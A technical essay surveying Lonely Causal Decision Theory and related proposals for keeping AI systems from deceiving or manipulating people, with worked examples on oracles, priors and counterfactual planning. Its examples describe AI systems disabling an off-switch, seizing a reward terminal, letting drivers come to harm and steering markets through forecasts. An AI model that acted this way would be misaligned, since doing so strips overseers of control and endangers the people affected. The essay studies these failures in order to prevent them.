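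The drawback of this solution is that LCDT no longer covers the part of the system that is improving. Training rewards results, and on many tasks a system gets better results if it can influence people. A world model that fails to label people as agents restores that influence, so training could favour faulty labels even though the system never chooses to abandon LCDT. This pressure should be weaker for pure imitation, where influencing bystanders doesn't make the imitation more accurate. Some pressure remains, though, because a system that labels fewer parts of its own simulation as agents can tune the simulation better.

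### From imitation to prediction

Forecasting resembles imitation, except that the event comes after the forecast and may depend on it. A forecast of a share price can easily affect that price, whereas a system that imitates a doctor's answer does not affect the answer it imitates.

Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (January 2023), consider an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. If a highly trusted oracle forecasts that the stock market will rise, people buy and the market rises, and if it forecasts a fall, people sell and the market falls. Either forecast would be correct, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the oracle gives.

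In one of their examples, announcing an 80 per cent chance of event A makes the chance 80 per cent, and announcing 30 per cent makes it 30 per cent. An oracle that maximises its expected score announces 80 per cent. Under a standard scoring rule, the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happens, its expected score is about −0.50 if it announces 80 per cent and −0.61 if it announces 30 per cent. It picks the more predictable future, whether or not that future is better for anyone. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a 2023 study by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues of how to use language models safely as predictors, warns that highly predictable worlds are not generally good ones, since dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

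Hudson and Treutlein would prefer an oracle that ignores the effects of its forecast when choosing it. They call such an oracle consequence-blind and equate it with one that follows LCDT. The causal part makes the oracle disregard non-causal connections, such as the fact that a copy of it would give the same forecast. The "lonely" part makes it disregard its effect on people, and a forecast can affect the world only through someone who acts on it.

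An LCDT oracle treats the chance of A as the same whatever it announces, so only one forecast is best and it has no futures to choose between. This makes its forecasts less accurate. If its fixed prior gives equal odds to its announcing 80 or 30 per cent, it announces 55, which may be wrong once people have heard it.

The equivalence also holds only if everything that reacts to the forecast is marked as an agent. An automated trading program that reads the forecast and sells will move the price just as a person would. If nobody has marked the program as an agent, an LCDT oracle takes that effect into account and can exploit it.

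Hubinger and colleagues list several other ways a forecast can affect its own accuracy or that of later forecasts. Other AI systems may predict what the oracle will say and act on that prediction, and the oracle's answers may change how many questions people ask and which ones. For this reason, they call consequence-blindness a somewhat nebulous idea, and they mention LCDT as one way to achieve part of it.

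They also expect that their predictors could safely do at most what a group of very capable people could do in roughly five years under perfect conditions, because they want the model to predict only people and never other AI systems. An LCDT imitator has a similar limit, since its objective doesn't reward it for doing better than whoever it imitates. HCH is appealing because it might raise that limit considerably.

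LCDT comes up in more recent work on forecasting. *Recursive forecasting* (Arun, April 2026), published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, deals with systems that pursue only near-term reward. To get a November election forecast from such a system in August, developers ask it to predict its September answer, which will in turn predict its October answer. They reward the August and September answers based on how well each predicts the next month's answer, and the October answer based on how well it predicts the election result.

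A published forecast could still make itself true. In Arun's example, AI companies read a forecast that their competitors will speed up, so they all speed up. Arun lists LCDT models among the possible answers, but warns that the known options have problems and would need at least some modification to work here. One complication is that the system's score depends on its own next forecast, which LCDT also counts as an agent's decision. LCDT would therefore cut links inside the chain of forecasts as well as the link to the public.

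### Whether anyone could train one

Hubinger was fairly optimistic at first. In November 2021 he argued that LCDT makes specifying myopia no harder than specifying what an agent is, and he suspected there were easier ways to specify myopia. He was right in that, given a reliable test for agents, the rest of the rule takes only a few lines, but that test still has to be found.

Shimi and Hubinger suggested ways to get a system to label agents. Large language models might learn to do this without special effort, since so much of their training text is about agents. Developers might also teach a system to copy how people talk about agents. People tend to see agency where there is none, so the system's mistakes would be on the cautious side.

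Developers can have a clear specification without knowing how to produce a system that meets it. Hudson and Treutlein assume that an oracle learns from historical records, in which its forecasts never changed the outcome. An oracle that ignores its influence and one that would exploit it score equally well on those records, so training gives no reason to expect either. In January 2023 they judged that a fully consequence-blind oracle was unlikely to arise by default, and knew of no way to structure training to make it more likely.

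They did see some hope for a weaker result, in which an oracle learns simply to report its estimated probabilities without trying to maximise its score. The two policies give identical answers in training, and honest reporting takes less calculation, so training might favour it. Such an oracle would have no preference between the 80 and 30 per cent forecasts, though something would still have to determine which one it gave.

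Developers can also approximate the effect in training by hiding a small random share of the oracle's answers until the questions resolve, and training it only on those. The oracle then learns to forecast as though nobody will read the answer. Hudson and Treutlein point out that this can fail because users who want a hidden answer will reword the question and ask again. And if OpenAI and DeepMind each had such an oracle, each oracle would forecast as though its own answer stayed hidden but people read the other's, so together they could still produce a self-fulfilling forecast.

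Hubinger and colleagues were no more hopeful about aiming for LCDT directly. They thought it would be extremely difficult to control which decision theory a predictive model learns, and they weren't sure that "decision theory" was the right concept for what such a model does. This was a retreat for Hubinger, who had helped to invent LCDT.

Researchers can at least try to test whether a model ignores the consequences of its actions. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* proposes a game in which a language model in effect plays against its own past and future selves. Cooperating lowers its reward now but raises it at the next step, so a model that ignores consequences should not cooperate. One difficulty raised in discussion of the test was that a model might cooperate merely because it imitates people who would. A suggested remedy was to run the game far from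 anything in the training data, perhaps in an invented language.

Even a clear result wouldn't show whether a model follows LCDT, because cooperating in this game increases the next reward, and that effect doesn't depend on anyone's later decision. An LCDT system that cared about the next reward would cooperate and fail the test.

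## The case that the loss is too great: inconsistent predictions and ignored harm

The defence of LCDT assumes that a system can hold people's decisions fixed and still reason sensibly about everything else. In the discussion under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Joe Collman and another AI safety researcher, Steven Byrnes, doubted this. In their view, people's actions are so closely connected to events around them that a system can hardly be wrong about the actions without being wrong about many of the events too.

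Byrnes questioned how the system could treat a person's decision as independent of its own when its action now may change which actions the person can take later.

### The kite

Collman gave the example of a person flying a kite while an LCDT system chooses between remarking on the lovely day and burning the kite. The person can move the kite left, move it right or gesture angrily. The system gives each of these a probability of 1/3, and the cut keeps those probabilities the same whatever the system does. So when it considers burning the kite, it still gives a probability of 2/3 to the person moving the kite afterwards. Collman asked what the system is supposed to imagine then, perhaps that the person's movements do nothing or that the fire fails to burn the kite.

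Shimi replied that the fixed prior determines the person's options as well as their choice. The system reasons as if the person already has some idea of what it will do, and as if nothing it does now can change that idea.

Collman reworked the example on those terms. Suppose the prior probability of burning is 0.1. The person then has all three options with probability 0.9 and can otherwise only gesticulate. To complete the arithmetic, suppose that fire always destroys the kite and that a person who has a kite flies it nine times in ten. The fixed response then includes a 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 chance that the person is flying the kite. When the system considers burning the kite, its predicted chance that the kite exists falls to zero, because fire destroys a kite without any decision by its owner, but its predicted chance that the person is flying it stays at 0.81.

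Collman considers it odd but not inconsistent for the system to hold fixed what someone chooses from a given set of options, because the system only has to assume that the person ignores what it does. But the options are facts about the world, and the system can't consistently hold them fixed while changing them.

### Affecting nothing, or contradicting itself

Almost any action changes what somebody can do later, if only slightly. When a robot picks up a book, the book's owner can no longer pick it up, and a program that fills a disk leaves less room for other people's files. Collman concluded that in any plausible model of the real world, a system can avoid influencing agents only by having no influence on anything.

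An LCDT system must therefore either believe that none of its actions has any effect, which gives it no reason to prefer one to another, or make predictions that contradict each other. In Collman's version, the system is 99 per cent certain that the kite no longer exists and 80 per cent certain that the person is still flying it. These probabilities are inconsistent, because nobody can fly a kite that doesn't exist.

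Shimi denied any contradiction, since the system chooses inside the cut graph, where nothing shows that the cuts are unreal. Collman later agreed that the cut model is coherent in its own terms. By "incoherent" Collman meant that it no longer corresponds to any distribution over real worlds. Shimi's reply explains why the system won't encounter the contradiction, but the system still scores the fire using a situation that can't happen. The same is true if the cut represents a preference rather than a belief, because the system then ranks its actions partly by impossible outcomes.

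Shimi also accepted that whenever an LCDT system changes a person's options, it fails to draw coherent conclusions about the result. He thought it didn't need to, because simulating HCH, or anything else, doesn't require changing what people can do. Collman answered that simulation may not require such changes but will cause them anyway, because after any action some agent's options will differ, "perhaps very slightly", from what the prior assumed.

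Those last words limit the objection. If an action lowers the chance that someone has a certain option from 0.900 to 0.899, the system's prediction will usually be wrong by only about a thousandth, which has little effect. Collman's argument shows that contradictions arise in nearly every case, but not that they are nearly always large. They are large when the system greatly changes what people can do, and a bad prediction tends to do the most harm in those cases. A system that picks the highest-scoring of many actions will also tend to pick ones whose scores the contradiction inflates.

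Hubinger accepted the inconsistency, which exists only at the moment of choice, and asked what bad things the system would do because of it.

Koen Holtman suggested that the person in the system's planning model would mime after the fire, making all the right gestures and perhaps holding a string with nothing on the end. He found this weird but wouldn't call it a contradiction, because a causal model always returns a score for any action, though the score may be strange. He acknowledged that a bad model could produce bad decisions, especially when the cuts give it combinations unlike anything it learned from.

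Holtman thought of consistency as a matter of degree. His own designs change only the software that the planning model attributes to the system's computer and don't alter the model's physical world, which he considered more coherent than LCDT's cuts. But he also thought the right kind of garbage might suppress a dangerous incentive while the system remains good at its job.

The damage from a strange score depends on what the utility function measures. Suppose burning the kite provides warmth worth 0.1, and the system also gets utility 1 if the kite is in the air. Leaving the kite alone is worth 0.81 and burning it is worth 0.1, since the system predicts that a burnt kite can't fly. Now suppose the system gets the 1 when the person makes kite-flying movements. Leaving the kite alone is still worth 0.81, but burning it is worth 0.91, so the system burns it and expects the person to make the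 movements without a kite. A CDT system would leave the kite alone under either measure, because it predicts that people without kites don't usually make those movements.

### The same facts in a different graph

Collman noticed that under LCDT even whether the kite exists is "an artefact of the way we draw the initial diagram". One graph might make the kite's existence depend on whether the system burned it, and another on whether the person is able to fly it. The two descriptions agree in the real world. After the cut, however, burning destroys the kite in the first graph but not in the second, where its existence depends on something LCDT holds fixed.

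The same problem arises in Collman's first reply to Hubinger's question, the example of a system that deletes itself to free memory. Suppose free memory is worth 0.1 to the system, and its later self has a 0.9 probability of doing a job worth 5 if it still exists. The fixed prior assumes that the system doesn't delete itself.

If the graph has an arrow straight from deletion to free memory, staying is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and deletion is worth 4.6. The system deletes itself and expects the job to get done anyway. In reality, deletion is worth only 0.1, because the job doesn't get done. Suppose instead that the arrow runs from deletion to the later self's memory use, and from there to free memory. If the graph counts that memory use as part of the later self, the cut holds it fixed, so deletion frees no memory in the calculation. Both actions are then worth 4.5, and any small penalty for deletion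 makes the system stay.

Adding an intermediate step to a path doesn't change an action's value under CDT, as long as the graph still describes the same effects. Under LCDT, adding a step can change the choice if that step belongs to an agent.

Shimi and Hubinger's test problems were unlikely to reveal this, because the prior makes no difference there. They noted that the prior can affect the system's choice only if the system can influence some later node by a path with no agent on it, and an agent downstream of the system also influences that node. Most objects that people and machines share meet both conditions. A kite in the air does, for example, since the fire and the person's hands both affect it.

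Someone drawing a graph by hand could at least choose the arrows with care, but nobody chooses them in a learned model. Holtman pointed out that one node in a learned model may stand for a large part of the system's surroundings, including vases, conveyor belts and people. If the system marks that node as an agent, it also treats the vases as beyond its influence, and if it leaves the node unmarked, the people lose their protection. Holtman suggested splitting the node to separate out the people, and thought that even imperfect marking would suppress some deceptive manipulation. That seems right, but it doesn't determine which of two equally accurate graphs the system should use.

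### Harm that passes through people's decisions

Collman's other objection, which doesn't depend on any contradiction, is that LCDT ignores effects that run through people's decisions, so the system will accept any amount of harm caused that way for a tiny gain by any other route. Collman expected it to behave unacceptably "for almost all goals in almost all environments" where such side effects are possible.

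Suppose a system controls an electric sign that warns drivers about a flooded road. A driver takes the road with probability 0.01 if the sign is on and 0.6 if it is off. The system's utility function subtracts 100 if the driver enters the water. Switching off the sign saves electricity worth 0.001.

A CDT system values leaving the sign on at −1 and switching it off at about −60, so it leaves the sign on. An LCDT system treats taking the road as the driver's decision and assumes its own action can't affect it. If its prior gives the two actions equal odds, it uses the same probability of 0.305 that the driver takes the road, whichever action it considers. It therefore values leaving the sign on at −30.5 and switching it off at −30.499, and switches it off. It would make the same choice if the penalty were a million instead of 100.

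The system ignores this harm even though its designers included it in the objective, so the problem is not an incomplete objective. LCDT does count direct harm, so the same system would not push a car into the water to save electricity. Its objective also doesn't reward drowned drivers. Even if it did, an LCDT system would have no incentive to lure them onto the road, whereas a CDT system would look for ways to do so. But drivers are still at risk, since people often come to harm through their own decisions, such as when they take the absence of a warning to mean they are safe or follow an instruction that leaves something out.

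Hubinger answered, as he had for self-deletion, that developers could correct such behaviour in training. LCDT was meant only to produce a system that doesn't deceive, not an aligned one. He added that a system that imitates HCH can gain without going through another agent only by matching HCH's answer more closely. Collman agreed that LCDT seemed to prevent deception but didn't see how developers would find a system that consistently did the right thing in training. They could directly penalise switching off the sign, and that penalty would work under LCDT, but they would need another for each of the other ways the system could lead people into harm. Shimi and Hubinger had turned to a broad rule because they didn't want to look for deceptive behaviours one by one, but LCDT would leave developers looking for harmful side effects that way.

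Side effects can also be a problem for a simulator. For example, it might adjust its internal components to make them more useful and occasionally turn one into an agent. Collman accepted that an LCDT system wouldn't aim to create agents, but it might create them by accident and then reason badly about them. Collman thought that complete indifference to influencing something was "fundamentally incompatible" with reliably avoiding its creation. A system has to care about a result to reliably avoid it, which is also why the driver gets no protection.

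### Collman's repair

Collman suggested removing the contradiction by changing the graph before the cut. The designer adds a node directly after the system's decision for the options that other agents are predicted to have. As many effects as possible then run through this node, and LCDT treats it as part of an agent.

In the kite example, suppose the person will next fly the kite in two months. A natural graph would run from the fire to the kite's existence, then through the events in between to the person's options. Collman's graph starts with a prediction of those options and works out the rest from it, including whether the kite exists. It has to use a prediction because the actual options come later, and causes can't run backwards in time.

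The table compares what each method predicts if the system burns the kite, using the earlier figures.

| Method | Chance that the kite exists | Chance that the person is flying it |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0 | 0 |
| LCDT | 0 | 0.81 |
| LCDT with predicted options | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The last row is consistent, since a person can fly a kite that exists. But it is wrong, because the system now calculates that setting fire to the kite makes no difference to whether the kite exists.

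Collman worried that, because most actions change someone's options, most would lead into a node that cancels their consequences, and the system would predict that it has almost no effect. LCDT normally leaves the robot free to help by fetching a dropped book. But moving the book changes whether its owner can pick it up from the floor. Under the repair, the robot therefore predicts the same probability that the book will be on the desk whatever it does, so it has no reason to fetch it.

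The repair could have one large benefit. In the earlier off-switch example, the LCDT system disabled the switch because it valued doing so at 9 and complying at 7. If the overseer's options include shutting the system down, the repair holds that option fixed even when the system cuts the wires. Disabling the switch is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, so the system complies.

However, this depends on how the graph describes the option. If the option is to press the switch, the overseer can still press it after the system has cut the wires, so the overseer's options are unchanged and disabling the switch is worth 9 again. Likewise, the kite's owner can still make all the movements of flying a kite. The repair removes the contradiction, but the system's choice still depends on how someone drew the graph, now because of how they described the options.

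Collman proposed the idea but was unsure whether it "throws the baby out with the bathwater", and left open how it would affect a simulator. Collman also acknowledged that it does not address side effects. Switching off the flood sign leaves the driver free to take either road, so the repaired system would still switch it off to save electricity. In November 2021, Collman still thought that LCDT removed the incentives it was meant to remove, but expected it to be "too broken to do anything useful".

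## Giving people a fixed response: what it restores and how much depends on the prior

The cut removes the system's influence on a person's decision, but the system still needs an assumption about what the person will do, which the fixed response supplies. Suppose a delivery robot is rolling towards a crossing, and pedestrians step out less often if they hear it coming. An LCDT robot assumes that the probability of somebody stepping out is the same whatever it does, say 0.2. This is enough to make it slow down, because braking reduces the danger even if the pedestrian's decision doesn't change. But it has no reason to ring its bell, which works only by changing what the pedestrian decides.

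A system can therefore predict people, imitate them and plan around them, but it cannot set out to inform or persuade them. How well it plans depends on the fixed response, which depends on the prior over its own actions.

### Planning in an edited model

LCDT is one case of a general method that Holtman calls counterfactual planning. The designer finds every path to value in the system's learned world model that runs through something the system shouldn't try to control. The designer then deletes arrows on those paths or reattaches them elsewhere, and the system plans in the edited model. Deleting the system's utility altogether would always remove the unwanted incentive, but the system would then have no reason to do anything. The hard part is finding an edit that removes the incentive and keeps the system useful.

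In Holtman's main example, people can correct the system's reward function through an input terminal. In one time step, the system can either make 10 paperclips or type in a new function that gives a reward of 10^10000 per step. With an accurate model, it types in the new function, and it would fight people for control of the terminal even with a 1 per cent chance of winning. Holtman reroutes the arrows so that the model calculates all future rewards with the function the terminal shows now. Typing in a new function then adds no future reward and means making 10 fewer paperclips now, so the system makes paperclips.

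This edit also gives people a fixed response, but it doesn't use a prior over the system's actions. The system plans as though today's instructions will always apply. However, Holtman fixes only the terminal's signal, so the people in the edited model can still react in other ways. In one of his simulated examples, they physically attack the system because their terminal no longer works. LCDT would hold that reaction fixed too, since attacking is a decision, but it would then need a way to assign a probability to an attack.

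### When the prior changes the choice

The prior matters only when both of Shimi and Hubinger's conditions hold: the system can affect some outcome by a path with no agent on it, and an agent downstream of the system also affects that outcome.

In the earlier door example, the system could only ask or stay silent, so it had no path to the door that avoided the person. Now suppose it can also force the door, which costs 0.3 and works with probability 0.9. As before, an open door is worth 1, asking costs 0.1, and the person opens the door with probability 0.9 if asked and 0.05 otherwise. If the fixed response gives the person a probability p of opening the door, waiting is worth p. Forcing is worth

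1 − 0.1 × (1 − p) − 0.3 = 0.6 + 0.1p

because the door stays shut only if both the person and the crowbar fail. Forcing is better when p is below two thirds. The last column of the table shows what the chosen action is really worth.

| Prior probability of asking | Assumed chance of help | Value of waiting | Value of forcing | Choice | Real value of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.605 | Force | 0.605 |
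| 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.6475 | Force | 0.605 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.69 | Wait | 0.05 |

The LCDT system switches from forcing to waiting when the prior on asking rises above about 0.73. Below that, it breaks through a door that the person would probably have opened on request, and above it, it waits for help that is unlikely to come because it hasn't asked. A CDT system would ask, which is worth 0.8. An LCDT system never asks, because by its calculation asking is always worth 0.1 less than waiting.

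Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee that the prior matters. In the flood-sign example, the electricity saved and the driver's fate both affect the system's utility, but the saving is worth 0.001 whether or not the driver takes the flooded road. The system therefore switches off the sign under any prior. In the door example, forcing is worth less if the person was going to open the door anyway, so the system's prior about the person matters.

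### Priors based on past behaviour, and equal odds

Shimi and Hubinger left open whether the prior should take account of past events. Holtman saw this as a setting that designers could adjust to balance usefulness against protection from manipulation.

One natural source for the prior is the system's own record. If designers updated the prior from what the system had done at previous doors, the probability of asking would gradually approach zero, because an LCDT system never asks. A system that started out confident that it would ask would wait at the first few doors and then begin forcing them. Its forecast of people would by then be accurate, since people do stay put 95 per cent of the time when nobody asks them, but the greater accuracy would only lead it to act without them.

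Holtman worried about a different effect of an informed prior. In his football example, the system shoots better to the left, so under a reasonable prior it usually shoots left. The goalkeeper in its planning model therefore tends to dive left, so the system shoots right. Holtman proposed a random prior that favors neither side, to remove the benefit of doing something unexpected.

Shimi replied that LCDT cuts no causal links in this case, and Holtman then agreed that the prior would matter only in a repeated game, where the goalkeeper learns from earlier shots.

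An invented version shows the effect the prior could then have. The system picks one side for a whole series of penalties, and the goalkeeper soon learns to dive that way. A shot to the left scores with probability 0.5 if the goalkeeper dives left, and a shot to the right scores with probability 0.3 if the goalkeeper dives right. If the goalkeeper dives the wrong way, the shot scores with probability 0.9.

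Suppose the system's prior gives an 80 per cent chance that the goalkeeper will dive left. The system then values kicking left at 0.58 and kicking right at 0.78, so it kicks right. Once the goalkeeper learns this, the system scores only 30 per cent of the time. If the prior instead gives equal odds to each dive, kicking left is worth 0.7 and kicking right 0.6. The system kicks left and scores half the time, as a CDT system would.

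Equal odds help here, but at the door they make the system use force. They also depend on how somebody lists the actions. If the list contains asking, silence and force, asking gets a probability of one third, and the system breaks the door. If it contains six ways of phrasing the request, along with silence and force, asking gets three quarters and the system waits, even though the extra phrasings add nothing to what it can do.

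### "I will do nothing further" and "I will carry on"

The system's own later decisions also need a fixed response, and that response determines whether the system can carry out long plans. Shimi and Hubinger gave the example of a system that starts building a paperclip factory because it expects its later self to continue. Work done now makes the factory easier to finish without influencing anyone's decision, so the cut preserves that benefit.

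Byrnes compared two priors. A system that assumes it will do nothing after the present moment won't start a plan with several steps, but one that assumes it will go on choosing much as it does now will take the first step, expecting to take the next. Shimi agreed, but added that the plan must not depend on any agent between the system's work and the factory. If the system has to persuade builders to turn up, the plan has no value to it under either prior.

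Suppose laying the foundations today costs 1, and finishing the factory tomorrow, which requires the foundations, brings 10. If the system assigns probability c to doing tomorrow's work, starting is worth 10c − 1. Under the do-nothing prior, c = 0 and starting is worth −1. With c = 0.9, it is worth 8.

Shimi and Hubinger thought such a plan would require the system to believe strongly that it would take the later action. But in this example, any probability above 10 per cent is enough, and the threshold falls as the payoff grows. To rule out long plans with very large payoffs, designers would need a prior that puts almost all its probability on doing nothing. That would also rule out harmless plans, including careful thinking that takes several steps.

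Holtman limits long plans more directly by having a system plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, though it acts indefinitely. Such a system never develops new abilities whose benefits come only beyond those steps, and its overseers have less of its future behaviour to foresee. Mistakes in its goals about the distant future also matter less for immediate safety. The limit applies no matter how much a plan would gain, but it restricts every kind of long plan, whereas the LCDT cut applies only to plans that work by influencing decisions.

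### Assuming the worst about people

Designers could also avoid the question of what the system will do by having it assume the worst about everyone else. Shimi and Hubinger considered such a variant, Nash LCDT, which makes the same cut and then assumes that other agents will choose whatever gives the system the least utility. They also considered Nash CDT, in which these hostile agents can see what the system does before they respond.

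Nash LCDT performs badly on some of Shimi and Hubinger's test problems. When a person scores the system's answer, for example, the system expects the person to approve and disapprove in a way that makes every answer equally good, so they couldn't say what it would do. They also doubted that such a suspicious system would be competitive, since "paranoid people are rarely that productive in the real world".

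At the door, the system would assume that the person never helps, and would use force. The off-switch case is more worrying. In the earlier example, running was worth 10 and the system expected a press with probability 0.3, so it left the switch alone if disabling it would reduce its payoff by more than 3. Under Nash LCDT, the system is certain that the switch will be pressed. It therefore expects nothing from leaving the switch alone, and disables it if doing so would reduce its payoff by less than 10.

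An overconfident prior does better in this example. Suppose the system could have talked the overseer out of pressing, and its prior assigns a probability above 0.8 to its doing so. It then expects a press with probability below 0.1, so disabling the switch is no longer worthwhile at the original penalty of 1. Persuasion has no value under LCDT either. The system leaves both the overseer and the switch alone because its prior wrongly predicts that it will persuade the overseer.

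Designers might therefore choose a false assumption because it leads to safer behaviour. Holtman similarly suggests that if a system might fight people over resources, the designer could give the people in its planning model weapons or allies they don't really have, which would make the system less willing to start a fight. But he warns that this could make the system with the input terminal more dangerous. Priors could cause the same trouble, since an assumption that keeps the system away from the off-switch might also make it wait uselessly at a door.

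### Cutting the arrows that leave the person

LCDT cuts the arrows that lead into a person's decision. Holtman suggested that it may be easier to keep those arrows and cut the ones that lead out of the decision. The designer then adds a new node that generates the person's actions from a chosen distribution, and attaches the outgoing arrows to that node.

In the door example, the model would still show that the person gets up when asked. But whether the door opens would depend on the new node, which gives the same probability whether or not the system asks. If that probability is 0.475, each action has the same value as it does in ordinary LCDT with equal odds. This lets designers take the distribution from anywhere, such as records of how often people open doors, without calculating it from a prior over the system's actions. The graph is also simpler. Holtman pointed out that drawing the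 usual calculation for ten later decisions would require ten extra diagrams to supply their inputs.

He also suggested that the new nodes could use earlier events to make better predictions. This could fix the shed example, where the system assumed that its later self would ignore the overseer's choice of design, and so started building before the overseer had chosen. Suppose one new node picks the first design with probability 0.6, and a second node, representing the system's later self, builds whichever design the first node picks. Waiting is now worth 1 and starting on the likelier design is still worth 0.6, so the system waits. It still has no reason to sway the overseer, because nothing it does this morning affects the node that makes the choice.

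This restores the system's ability to wait for an instruction and then follow it, which is a substantial gain. But designers have to choose the inputs carefully. If the inputs to the overseer's new node also included what the system had said that morning, the system could once again gain by persuading the overseer.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Choosing a prior is especially hard for an oracle, because people react to its answer, which is often about what those people will do. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) calls a prediction a fixed point, or self-fulfilling, if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. An event can have several such predictions, as with the stock market forecasts described earlier.

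Ignoring consequences doesn't fully solve this. Hudson and Treutlein point out that a sophisticated oracle may find a copy of itself in the world it is predicting. That copy is predicting a world with another copy in it, and so on. The oracle could settle on a fixed point of this chain without preferring it, and nobody would know in advance which fixed point it would be.

They suggest replacing the oracle's own answers, wherever they appear in the predicted world, with either a prior over its answers or the answers of a simpler oracle. The chain then stops after one step, and only one forecast is correct for the resulting world. They leave open which prior or simpler oracle to use.

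An invented example shows how much depends on the prior. A share price rises with probability 0.6 if the oracle says nothing, 0.9 if it announces "rise" and 0.05 if it announces "fall". The oracle must announce one or the other, and gets a reward of 1 if it is right.

| How the oracle chooses | Expected score for "rise" | Expected score for "fall" | Announcement | Real chance of a rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
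| CDT | 0.9 | 0.95 | Fall | 0.05 |
| Prior that it stays silent | 0.6 | 0.4 | Rise | 0.9 |
| Prior with equal odds on "rise" and "fall" | 0.475 | 0.525 | Fall | 0.05 |

The CDT oracle announces a fall because the announcement makes the market easier to predict. The LCDT oracle with an equal-odds prior ignores that effect, but it makes the same announcement and the price still falls. If its prior put more than about 53 per cent on "rise", it would announce a rise. LCDT removes the oracle's incentive to move the market, but the announcement still moves the price, and a small change in the prior can reverse the direction.

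A simpler oracle has even more control in this example. If the simpler oracle would output "rise", the main oracle predicts a rise with probability 0.9 and outputs "rise" too. If it would output "fall", so does the main oracle. Hudson and Treutlein warn that letting the main oracle influence which replacement gets used would be risky, though they think specifying a particular model could be quite easy. Whoever specifies the model may still be choosing what happens to the market.

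### The case for assuming silence

Silence is the most natural baseline, and researchers had proposed it for oracles before LCDT. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke's *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) introduced the idea of rewarding an oracle only for answers that nobody reads, and called such a system a counterfactual oracle. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) drew this as two linked worlds, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. The reward depends only on the unread answer, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the world where people read its answer.

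In Holtman's version, people in the planning model see a blank screen, while real people see every answer. This avoids hiding real answers, but the system has no direct experience of blank screens to learn from. Holtman suggests using past occasions when people read an answer to an unrelated question, since that would have told them as little as a blank screen.

In his comments on LCDT, Holtman observed that a counterfactual oracle breaks the first link in the causal chain from its answer to people's decisions, whereas LCDT breaks the last. Breaking the first link also stops effects that never reach a person. In the planning model, a trading program that nobody has marked as an agent also gets a blank screen instead of the answer, so the oracle can't gain by influencing it.

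Making predictions on the assumption that the oracle stays silent works well for warnings. If an oracle predicts that a dam will burst because nobody has inspected it, people want that forecast to become false once they read it. Holtman notes that questions about future risks call for this kind of self-defeating answer.

Giving people a fixed response works less well when they would act only because of the answer. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* gives the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle's answer is informative only if somebody tests the treatment even when the answer stays hidden.

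Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects more generally that people who ask a question know they will read the answer, so a forecast for a world where they don't read it describes the wrong world. Heitzig would let the answer influence people but stop the oracle from choosing between self-fulfilling answers.

In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. If she gets no answer, the chance is 40 per cent. Announcing 10, 80 or 90 per cent would make that figure correct, although 80 is unstable because a slightly different forecast would lead away from it. Heitzig's oracle reports a set of probabilities. It starts with the chance if it gives no answer, adds the result of announcing that figure, and keeps adding the results of announcing any part of the set until nothing new appears. Under fairly mild conditions, and if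 the oracle reports only unbroken ranges, the range runs from the no-answer figure to the self-fulfilling figure that repeated questioning would reach.

The startup example breaks one of those conditions, because an ambiguous answer unsettles the founder. The set runs from 10 to about 26 per cent, with a few scattered values up to 40, and excludes 80 and 90. A wider variant that includes every self-fulfilling figure runs from 10 to 90 per cent, so the founder learns little from it.

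Heitzig's rule gives the oracle no choice, but the result still depends on the silent baseline. Repeated questioning leads down to 10 per cent because the baseline of 40 is below the unstable figure of 80. From a baseline of 85, it would lead up to 90. A fixed response has the same weakness, although the founder can at least see from Heitzig's set that her reaction matters.

Other proposals avoid choosing a baseline. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes a predictor that forecasts its own effects but never trains on them. A separate program chooses between self-fulfilling answers using written criteria that people can audit. If no answer is self-fulfilling, the program can pick one that comes close to being self-fulfilling. The forecast still includes people's reactions, so safety depends on the training and the criteria instead of on a prior.

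*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) uses conditional forecasts to make correct answers possible. For instance, an oracle could forecast the share price separately for heavy and light buying. If its announcement affects the price only through the amount of buying, both forecasts stay correct after people read them. Neither forecast covers how much buying there will be, which is what the announcement changes.

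### What no prior can restore

A well-chosen prior can make an LCDT system much more capable. The system can prepare for a likely shutdown by saving its files, or leave a door alone because someone is about to open it. With suitable inputs to the new nodes, it can also wait for an instruction. But no prior gives it a reason to ask for anything. By the formula for an action's value, the difference between asking and staying silent is

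V(ask) − V(silence) = Σₕ P∗(h) × (E[U | do(ask), h] − E[U | do(silence), h])

Once the person's decision h is settled, the only effect of a request for the door is its penalty of 0.1, so the expression in brackets is −0.1 for every h. The probabilities P∗(h) add up to 1, so the total is −0.1 whatever the prior.

Even a perfectly accurate prior wouldn't lead the system to warn the patient about the harmful drug, because a fixed response contains only one distribution and can't represent the effect of a warning. Letting the distribution vary with what the system says would restore the value of both warning and lying.

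## Keeping some human influence: approaches that remove only the harmful routes

LCDT treats a warning and a lie alike because both work through the listener's decision. Several researchers have looked for a finer distinction. A doctor's warning helps by changing what the patient knows, while a salesperson's flattery changes what the customer wants. A designer might therefore block influence on what people want and allow influence on what they know, but it is hard to say exactly where one ends and the other begins.

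### Letting influence pass through one decision

The simplest way to relax LCDT is to let the system's influence pass through a fixed number of decisions before cutting it. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Shimi and Hubinger defined a family of such rules called LCDT[N], where N is the number of decisions. LCDT[0] is LCDT itself, and the rule approaches CDT as N grows.

With N = 1, the system can rely on one person's response. When a person scores its output, only that person's decision comes between the output and the score, so the system again has a reason to give the answer the person wants. It would also ask someone to open a door. But the limit allows lies as well as requests, because a false shout of "fire" also passes through only one decision. In the earlier door example, the shout works more often than asking.

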